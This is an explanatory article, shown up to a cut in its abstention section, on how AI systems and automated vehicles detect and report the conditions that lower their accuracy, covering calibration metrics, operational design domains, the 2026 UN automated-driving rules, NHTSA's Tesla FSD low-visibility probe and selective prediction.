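# Can AI models report which conditions lower their accuracy?

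## What does it mean for a model to report the conditions that lower its accuracy?

An AI system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Developers usually measure it on a set of test cases and publish a single average, but the system may do much better than average in some conditions and much worse in others. For example, a camera system that reliably detects pedestrians by day may miss them on a wet night. People who depend on such a system would like it to report which conditions make it less accurate, in time for them to respond.

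Engineers took up the problem before today's chatbots existed. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme on machines that assess their own competence, on the grounds that autonomous systems gave no feedback when weather or light changed how well they worked. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, described a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in those conditions, and that it has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. The programme has since ended. According to its summary page, DARPA's *CAML*, it was meant to address learning systems' inability to communicate how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

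### Conditions and conditional accuracy

A condition is a describable circumstance of use, such as fog, a blurred image, a long document or a subject area, over which one can average a system's results. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers within one condition, written P(correct | c). Overall accuracy is the weighted sum of the conditional ones:

P(correct) = Σ P(c) × P(correct | c)

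where P(c) is how often condition c occurs.

Roboticists draw the same distinction in words. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that must avoid a gang of thieves on motorcycles. A broad statement of the truck's competence is that it can drive the city streets safely with heavy loads in hot, humid weather. A statement tied to conditions is that it can avoid the gang over 80 km on this road network, carrying 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher can use the second statement to decide when not to send the truck out.

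How narrowly to define the conditions is a choice. "Fog" includes both thin haze and dense fog, so accuracy in fog is itself an average. Narrower conditions give more detail, but the accuracy for each is then based on fewer cases, which is also the problem with the second car's 99%.

### Three abilities

To give a useful report, a system has to detect the condition, have a roughly correct estimate of its effect on accuracy, and report it in time. A system can lack any one of these abilities and still have the others. For example, a car may have a fog detector but no estimate of how fog affects its pedestrian detection. Another car's manual may give the exact effect, but that does not help if the car cannot detect fog. A car with both the detector and the estimate may still raise the alarm too late, when the pedestrian is ten metres away.

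Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, scored the first two abilities separately. Their system, built for the DARPA programme, monitored an image network that estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other settings, and a second program learned which conditions governed the network's performance. That program scored above 95% on identifying those conditions. Its predictions of performance scored 80% when it used a coarse summary of a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when it used the full detail. The simulator's fixed set of weather conditions made the test easier, and the scores don't show how well the program would do in other weather. The design does show that a separate program can report a model's weak conditions.

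*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) calls for a leading indicator, meaning a warning that comes before reliability falls. How early it must come depends on who has to act on it. A driver taking back the wheel needs some seconds, a mission planner may need hours, and the reader of a chatbot's answer needs the warning only before relying on the answer.

### Two kinds of report

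Zhou's two cars make advance statements, each describing a whole class of cases before the journey begins. Such statements help someone decide whether to use the system at all. A system can also attach a confidence to one case, such as 70% for the shape now in front of the camera, which helps someone decide whether to rely on that particular answer.

Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, sort a robot's self-assessments by when it gives them. Assessments before a task help with planning, those during it report progress and deviations, and those afterwards explain what happened. The explanations come too late to serve as advance statements about that task, but they provide a record for later ones. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot stored a success probability of 0.9 for a dance routine, along with a requirement that it remain standing throughout. For a routine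 it had never performed, it multiplied the success probabilities of the separate steps. The same 0.9 applied to every floor and every level of light, so it was a broad advance statement.

Statements made in advance can also become outdated. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that people working with a robot on short, simple tasks had fewer task failures when it reported its expected performance beforehand. According to the paper, such a report can quickly become inaccurate in longer or more complex tasks, and the human may then push the robot past its limits without noticing.

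### An example: clear weather and fog

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and that 10% of cases are foggy. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Suppose also that it reports 86% confidence in every answer.

This confidence is perfectly calibrated, which is the usual standard. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs, the outcomes among the cases given that value average exactly v. Our system outputs only one value, 86%, and 86% of its answers are correct. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that any predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall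 average is perfectly calibrated. All cases share one forecast, so the only frequency to check is the average itself.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this ideal. It is the average gap, over all cases, between a stated confidence p and the frequency of correct answers among cases with that confidence:

ECE = E[ | P(correct | p) − p | ]

In practice, researchers group similar confidences into bins, often ten. The constant 86% has an ECE of zero because its errors cancel. It is 4 points too low in clear weather, which makes up 90% of cases, and 36 points too high in fog, which makes up the other 10%. Weighted by how often they occur, the two errors are 3.6 points each, in opposite directions.

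The 86% figure doesn't show that fog lowers accuracy, and it becomes wrong when the share of foggy cases changes. If half of all cases are foggy, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, but the reported figure is still 86%.

Calibration alone, then, does not determine whether a forecast is useful. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a constant 50% forecast of rain, which is perfectly calibrated, with a miscalibrated forecast that almost always gives 100% before rain and 0% before dry weather. The second forecast's expected payoff is at least as high whatever decision a user faces.

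One fix is to require calibration within each condition as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) named this multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated within every set of cases in a chosen family of sets, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to groups of prompts, so if medicine is one of the groups, the scores must be right on average across medical questions. If the family includes clear weather and fog, the constant 86% fails this requirement. However, someone has to choose the family, and multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibration within a condition that nobody thought to include.

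### What the other measures catch and miss

Error-detection AUROC measures whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, defines it as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half, so a constant confidence of 86% scores 0.5, which is chance. This is the measure that matters to someone who wants a system to withhold its doubtful answers.

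Near-constant confidence does occur in practice. Ferdous asked a small model that handles both images and text to name the dishes in clear photographs and state its confidence. The model was right 99% of the time and stated a confidence close to 90% almost regardless of the picture. On a chart of confidence against accuracy, its stated confidence looked much like the probabilities it had assigned to its own words, yet the AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the probabilities. With about 100 photographs, 99% accuracy means a single wrong answer, so the exact AUROC values deserve little weight. But the chart's failure to distinguish the two measures does not depend on those values.

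A third measure applies to conditions instead of single cases. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compare the rate of some behaviour that a model predicts for each condition with the measured rate, and compute the correlation across conditions. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. They also compute the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap, and the signed bias, which shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average.

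Four invented confidence signals for the same system show how the measures disagree.

| Signal | Confidence given | ECE, 10% fog | ECE, 50% fog | AUROC, 10% fog | AUROC, 50% fog | Correlation across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 86% always | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fog-aware | 90% in clear weather, 50% in fog | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 99% in clear weather, 95% in fog | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1 |
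| Error-spotting | 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fog-aware signal is what a perfect advance statement looks like when a system repeats it on every case, and its AUROC is a modest 0.65. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the arithmetic behind this, for repeated attempts at mathematics problems. AUROC compares pairs made of one right and one wrong answer. If λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group, then

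AUROC = λ × AUROC(within groups) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between groups)

A signal that is constant within each group scores 0.5 on the first part. With weather as the grouping, 63% of the pairs have the same weather and score 0.5, and the rest score 0.9, so the total is 0.65. The signal identifies fog perfectly but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in fog.

The error-spotting signal has the opposite weakness. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its confidence in fog averages 85% when its accuracy there is 50%, so anyone who took the numbers at face value would keep driving.

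Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are at the right level. The overconfident signal scores a perfect 1 because it places fog below clear weather, even though its estimate of accuracy in fog is 95%. With only two conditions, any correct ordering scores 1, so the measure needs many conditions to be informative. Mean absolute error does reflect the overconfidence, since the average gap over the two conditions is 27 points for the overconfident signal and zero for the fog-aware one. But it ignores ordering, so the constant signal, at 20 points, ranks ahead of the overconfident one, even though only the overconfident one places fog below clear weather.

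### When the mix of conditions changes

The move from 10% fog to 50% is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data developers used to build or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test sets for such shifts, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as photographs from different cameras or records from different hospitals. A shift may change only the proportions of the domains, as with the fog, or it may introduce a domain that was absent from training, as a first snowfall would. Even the fog-aware signal would not help in snow, because it has no figure for that condition.

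Covariate shift is a narrower term for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. More frequent fog is an example, because a foggy picture of a pedestrian is still a picture of a pedestrian. A hospital that revises its criteria for a diagnosis causes a different kind of shift, since the same scan may now have a different correct label. Under covariate shift, average accuracy can fall from 86% to 70% even though no single picture has become harder.

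The mix also affects AUROC, as the fog-aware signal's rise from 0.65 to 0.74 shows, and the effect can be much larger. A signal could separate right from wrong answers perfectly in clear weather, and perfectly in fog, but give every foggy answer a higher value than any clear one. With no fog its AUROC would be 1. At 10% fog it would be 0.66, and at 50% it would be 0.46, which is worse than chance. Mixing can also reverse comparisons between signals in real data. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 answers from four sets of questions. It reports 66 pairs in which one method had a higher AUROC than the other on all four sets but a lower one on some mixture of them. A published AUROC therefore describes a signal together with the mix of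 cases in the test.

### Four sorts of condition

A condition can be the physical surroundings (light, weather), the quality of the input (blur, compression, noise), the length of the text a system must read, or the subject or type of task. Makers of automated vehicles deal mostly with physical surroundings and list the permitted conditions in an operational design domain. Most research on language models concerns the subject or type of task.

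Some kinds of conditions are easier to recognise than others. A program can count the words in a document exactly, but it has to estimate the thickness of fog from a picture that the fog has obscured. A question's wording usually shows its subject but may not show how difficult it is.

Evidence about one sort of condition may not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which image models withstood artificially corrupted pictures but lost accuracy on pictures from a different dataset. They also cite a training method that helped on a standard set of photographs but consistently did harm on satellite images. Those results concern accuracy, but self-assessment also varies, even within one sort of condition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that the quality of language models' self-monitoring differs between subject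 areas, and *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found such differences on average across 33 models. Both compare only subject areas, so a model that gives sound warnings about chemistry questions may still give none about a blurred photograph.

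## How do automated vehicles state and detect the conditions they can handle?

Before an automated vehicle goes on the road, its maker declares in writing an operational design domain (ODD) for each system. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the system to operate, such as certain kinds of road below a certain speed. During the drive, software can check whether current conditions are inside the ODD, which engineers call ODD monitoring. Some cars also have software that judges whether the sensors are still working well, and this comes closest to a machine reporting its own loss of accuracy. The relevant conditions are physical surroundings, such as fog, snow and low sun, and their effects on sensors.

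### What an ODD contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also sets out six levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 5 the system can drive everywhere. Systems at levels 3 and 4 drive the vehicle themselves, but only inside an ODD. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), traces this wording to a 2016 US government definition, which listed road types, speed range, weather, and day or night.

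Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) partly addresses this with a shared vocabulary, which classifies the attributes that makers can use in an ODD, covering terrain and roads, weather, and traffic. Shakeri points out that such a list describes everything a vehicle might meet. An ODD is the part of that list that one maker has chosen for one vehicle, and it changes whenever the maker changes the sensors.

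Shakeri's sample specification has three statements. The system may operate only:

- on motorways,
- where pedestrians are prohibited,
- at speeds up to 60 km/h.

The manufacturer defines the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and authorities decide whether to accept it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how this could work in Germany. The manufacturer would submit its definition to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit, then ask a regional authority for permission to use a particular road, such as a highway in Berlin. A vehicle with a remote driver as backup would need two definitions, because the remote-driving equipment has different capabilities from the automated system. Regulators can also set limits that the ODD must stay within, as the UN rules on automated lane keeping quoted by DGITM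 do.

A declared boundary is therefore the manufacturer's claim about the car, and the car does not compute it. The claim is also coarse, because the specification only sorts conditions into inside or outside the boundary and gives no accuracy for either.

### Checking the boundary during the drive

Shakeri rewrites the three statements as a formula that a computer can evaluate. Each attribute has a set of possible values, each statement compares an attribute with a value, and the specification joins the statements with "and":

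(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The car's sensors supply a value for each attribute at the present time and place. Shakeri calls this list the current operational domain, or COD. It might be (motorway, false, 55 km/h). ODD monitoring then consists of checking whether the formula is true for that list:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

At 55 km/h on an empty motorway, all three statements are true, so the car is inside its ODD. It leaves the ODD if any of them becomes false.

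Translating even this small example into symbols changes its meaning. "Up to 60 km/h" includes 60, but the formula excludes it. More seriously, "where pedestrians are prohibited" refers to the law on that road, while "pedestrian present = false" refers to whether a pedestrian is there at the moment. If someone climbs out of a broken-down car on a motorway, the road still fits the original wording but no longer satisfies the formula.

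The test also covers only the attributes that the specification mentions. Shakeri proposes a "permissive assumption" that allows every value of any attribute the specification leaves out. The sample has no line about fog, so under this assumption the formula stays true in fog too thick to drive in. Adding a line about an attribute helps only if the car can measure it, and Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle with no detector for smoke in the air.

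Where the car does have a detector, the result depends on how well the detector works. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks that run between depots. It accepts that a truck in open traffic will sometimes leave its ODD, and sets out what a maker must show to argue that this creates no unreasonable risk. First, the truck must classify each attribute correctly, including the type of road and whether it is snowing. It must then compare these values with the permitted ones and conclude that it has left its ODD. If it has mistaken snow for rain, it will reach the wrong conclusion even if it makes the comparison correctly. Finally, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

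Small errors add up when there are many attributes. Suppose a specification has twenty statements that must all be true, and a car evaluates each correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. While the car is inside its ODD, a single error makes the whole formula false, so 18% of checks will wrongly indicate that the car has left its ODD. If exactly one statement is actually false, the car misses the exit only when it misjudges that statement and no other, which happens 0.8% of the time.

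That second figure is too optimistic because real errors depend on the weather. Fog that breaks a rule on visibility also blurs the camera that measures visibility, so the error rate may be far above 1% just when the reading matters. To reduce the false exits, a monitor can wait for several failed checks in a row before it acts, but this delays its response. Shakeri leaves for later work the question of how long a statement may stay false before the car has to respond.

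### Forecasting an exit

A test of present conditions raises its first alarm when the car is already outside its ODD. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, designed a monitor that warns earlier by forecasting the conditions. In their example the software looks ten steps of half a second ahead, or five seconds. They say the horizon should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety margin. At each step the software calculates

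P(conditions at time t + k lie outside the ODD | all data up to time t)

and compares the result with two thresholds. Above the higher one the car issues a critical warning, and between the two it issues a standard warning.

The forecast uses a model that separates the true state of the surroundings from the sensor's noisy reading of it. In the simplest version, the true state at the next step is the current state plus a random change, and each reading is the true state plus a random error. Suppose the ODD requires visibility of at least 100 metres, the software's current estimate is 130 metres, and its five-second forecast has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The limit is 1.5 standard deviations below the estimate, so the probability of crossing it is 7% if the forecast is bell-shaped. At an estimate of 110 metres, the probability is 31%. If the maker set the warning thresholds at 5% and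 25%, the driver would get a standard warning at 130 metres and a critical one at 110, both before the car reached the limit.

This simplest model treats a rise and a fall in visibility as equally likely, so its forecast stays centred on the present estimate. If a car drives into a fog bank and visibility falls steadily, the model will underestimate the danger until the fall has nearly happened. A version with a trend would warn sooner. Ríos Insua and colleagues also include a second kind of alert, for readings that the previous forecast had rated very unlikely. This would detect sudden dense fog, but only once the car had entered it.

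Whether a warning comes in time also depends on the driver. The same software uses signs such as head position and blinking to estimate whether the driver is alert, distracted or drowsy. If the driver does not respond and conditions become too dangerous, the car enters an emergency mode and stops. Five seconds is a short time for all this, since a car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in that time.

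Lower thresholds give earlier warnings but more false ones. Suppose visibility is about to fall below the limit in one out of every 1,000 five-second periods, and a monitor warns before 95% of those falls but gives a false warning in 1% of the other periods. The driver would hear about ten false warnings for every true one, and might start ignoring them. Ríos Insua and colleagues examined their method in a simulated case study, which cannot show how many false alarms it would produce on real roads.

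### Estimating degradation directly

The monitors above track the conditions around the car. A degradation monitor estimates how well the car's own equipment is coping with them. The two can disagree:

| | Sensors working well | Sensors degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A clear day on an approved motorway | Low sun shining into the camera on the same motorway, where the specification has no line about glare |
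| Outside the ODD | A clear day on a country road that the maker never approved | Thick fog on that country road |

An ODD monitor gives no warning about the low sun. The clear country road can be dangerous even with good cameras if the planning software has never handled a tractor pulling out of a field, but a degradation monitor gives no warning there.

The maker sets the ODD in advance, and anyone can compare it with the maker's test results. The system itself produces a degradation estimate as it operates, in circumstances that nobody may have tested. The program that Planer and Sierchio built for DARPA made degradation estimates, but its simulator supplied the true distance to every obstacle, which a car on the road doesn't have.

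A car on the road has no correct answers to check its detections against, but it can compare one sensor with another. Suppose that in the past minute its radar tracked 20 vehicles more than 50 metres ahead, and its camera detected 12 of them. The car can estimate that the camera is now finding about 60% of distant vehicles, without knowing whether fog, glare or dirt is the cause. With only 20 vehicles the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. The comparison also misses any vehicle that both sensors overlook, so it will overestimate the camera's detection rate if heavy spray obstructs both at once. A car that has only cameras must judge visibility from the images alone, and a flat grey image may show thick fog or an empty road under an overcast sky.

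With an estimate of this kind, a car can do more than hand over control or stop. It can slow down, for example. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research in which ODD monitoring triggers reduced operation before normal driving becomes unsafe. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 93 metres to stop from 110 km/h but only about 32 metres from 60 km/h. If fog has cut reliable detection to 50 metres, the car can stop before a stationary obstacle only at the lower of these speeds. To choose a safe speed, it needs a sound estimate of the detection distance, which a yes-or-no test of the ODD does not supply. The review also cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

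### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Delegates voted separately on two identical sets of rules because two treaties with different members govern the field, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News. One set, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual acceptance.

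The rules require manufacturers to describe the ODD in detail. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, the description must cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the traffic and other road users the system can handle. Shakeri's three-line sample, which omits weather and lighting, would fall well short of these requirements.

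The draft was more general about detection. Sidley quotes its requirement that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, and adds that it set no quantitative performance requirements. The draft therefore gave no minimum share of ODD exits that a car must detect. European law already treats the ability to detect these exits as a defining feature of an automated driving system. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of the rules on stopping such vehicles safely, describes the system as able to recognise the limits of its ODD and its own technical malfunctions without help.

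A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed on the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs under *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, changes the term for an ODD exit from "violation" to "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The parties agreed on this wording as a compromise. It suits exits that the car did not cause, such as when snow starts to fall during a journey.

What an automated vehicle must do when it reaches its limits depends on whether it has a person who can take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an account by a company that sells security software to carmakers, describes two classes of system. The first relies on a person to take over when asked, and must confirm that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The second class works without such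 a person, so no driver can respond to a late warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters amended the fallback requirements in the final version, so descriptions of the January draft are unreliable on this point.

The maker is mostly responsible for showing how well a car recognises its limits. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument about trucks leaving their ODD could form part of such a case. This approach lets a regulator question weak evidence on fog detection, but it doesn't give the public a figure for comparing cars.

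Regulation No. 185 is also not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) called it a draft in a notice to the treaty's members dated 30 July 2026. It will be adopted and take effect on 30 January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than one-fifth of the members object by then. AFP put the membership at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a waiting time of roughly one month, which cannot be right for Regulation No. 185.

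The regulation under the 1998 agreement is not directly binding, because each country decides whether to write it into national law. According to Sidley, the United States almost certainly will not do so.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in low visibility

Neither set of rules covers systems that only assist a driver. A separate UN regulation, available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, covers these systems and states that they "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is one such system. It can follow the road and respond to traffic, but a person must supervise it throughout and needs a prompt warning when it can no longer detect its surroundings.

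In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, so FSD lost a second sensor to check the cameras against. Tesla also used a software update to install a degradation detection system, which was meant to recognise when camera visibility was poor and warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It closed this first stage, numbered PE24031, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's closing memo, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one death and one injury. The conditions included sun glare and airborne obscurants, a term that includes fog and dust.

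In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Even by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine known crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA published no reasons for the other six, so we can't conclude that the update would have failed in them.

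Tesla has also said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA noted the statement, but in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had released the updated detector or which cars had it. Even if Tesla is right about glare, fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

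NHTSA opened a second stage, EA26002, on the day it closed the first. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the opening memo, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency extended its concern to the updated detector and said it would analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

This second stage, called an engineering analysis, is not a finding that the cars have a defect. It is the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months, according to the trade site Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule it would end around September 2027. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the new stage, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

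NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relayed Electrek's report on the requests. One covered an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us", along with the messages, test records and data behind it. The inquiry also covered the degradation alert, which Tesla had changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the alert's sound. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

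The failures that NHTSA describes are not spread evenly across the three abilities of detecting a condition, estimating its effect and reporting it in time. In some of the crashes the system did not detect a degraded state at all, and in others it alerted the driver too late. At 110 km/h, an alert one second before impact leaves about 31 metres, a third of the distance the car would need to stop even if the driver reacted in half a second. The change from a red alert with sound to a silent yellow one also affects reporting, because a driver looking elsewhere may miss the yellow alert however early it appears.

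It is harder to tell whether the system misjudged the effect of conditions it had detected. A detector that gives no warning in glare may have missed the glare, or detected it and rated it harmless. NHTSA's phrase "detect a degraded state" covers both faults. The first calls for better sensing, and the second for better data on how often FSD loses track of vehicles at each level of glare.

The nine crashes also do not show how often the detector fails, because the investigation started from crashes. It leaves out false alarms and every drive on which the system warned of fog in time and the driver took over. Some crashes may be missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of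 all drives in degraded visibility and the time between each warning and the moment the driver needed it. NHTSA plans to gather more information on what the updated system can detect and how it alerts drivers.

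## Can a model abstain when conditions lower its accuracy?

A model that answers questions or labels images can decline to answer, which is easier than slowing down, stopping or handing over control, as a self-driving car must when it can't detect the road. In selective prediction, a model declines whenever its confidence is below a threshold, so it needs no list of permitted conditions. If its confidence always matched its accuracy, it would abstain more often in fog without being programmed to recognise fog. In most experiments, however, confidence falls less than accuracy. Most of these experiments changed the subject or type of question, and a few changed the quality of an image.

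### The threshold and the answer rate

For each input, the model produces an answer and a confidence c, which is often just the probability it assigns to its top answer. A rule then compares the confidence with a threshold t:

answer if c ≥ t, otherwise abstain

The answer rate is the share of all cases that the model answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually lowers the error rate too. Researchers call the error rate "risk" and the answer rate "coverage", so a plot of the error rate at every answer rate is called a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is the error rate averaged over all answer rates, so a smaller area is better.

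Neither a model's answer rate nor its accuracy on the questions it answers is enough to judge how well it abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, against 72%. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison holds the answer rate fixed.

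### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a model should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs ε. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer when

1 − p < ε, or equivalently p > 1 − ε

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is 0.2. The model should then answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so its decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

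Some users would rather set a maximum error rate or a minimum answer rate than a fixed penalty for abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best strategy under all three rules is to rank inputs by expected error and answer those below a cut-off. With a fixed penalty, the cut-off equals the penalty and stays correct however often fog occurs. With a maximum error rate, the cut-off also depends on the mix of inputs, so it has to change when fog becomes more common.

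The fixed-cost rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows the true probabilities exactly in practice. A model that is overconfident in fog will therefore answer cases it should decline.

### One threshold in clear weather and in fog

Take the system from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. Suppose its developers give it one threshold, with these results:

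| | Share of cases answered | Accuracy when it answers | Accuracy it would have had on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Fog | 70% | 60% | 27% |

If 10% of cases are foggy, the system answers 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79% of them, and its accuracy on those is

(0.72 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.60) / 0.79 = 92%

If half of all cases are foggy, it answers 75%, and its accuracy on those is

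(0.40 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.60) / 0.75 = 79%

The error rate among answered cases has risen from 8% to 21%, while the answer rate has changed by only four percentage points. An operator can count abstentions as they happen but can't count errors without knowing the correct answers, so the operator sees little sign of the problem.

Confidence still carries information in fog. Zhang and colleagues break the error rate into parts, and for a model whose answers stay the same their formula reduces to

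error rate among answered cases = (e − (1 − a) × w) / a

where e is the error rate without abstention, a is the answer rate, and w is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In clear weather w is 30%, and in fog it is 73%. The system's abstentions are thus better aimed in fog, but there are far too few of them. Even a perfect selector, which withheld only wrong answers, would have to abstain on 47% of foggy cases to bring the error rate down to 5%.

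A stricter threshold for foggy cases would help. Suppose it cut the share of foggy cases answered to 30% and raised accuracy on them to 85%. With half of all cases foggy, accuracy on answered cases would return to 92%, and the answer rate would fall to 55%. But the software would have to detect fog to switch thresholds, and selective prediction had seemed to avoid that problem.

### Question answering on unfamiliar material

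The founding experiment on language tested a model on a mixture of this kind, with unfamiliar questions in place of fog. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by picking out words from the passage. Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other collections, which included trivia and questions about news articles. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% in four of the other collections, and 18% in the fifth.

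The model was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence was still too high for its accuracy. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, it will answer both kinds of question at that confidence level despite the difference in accuracy.

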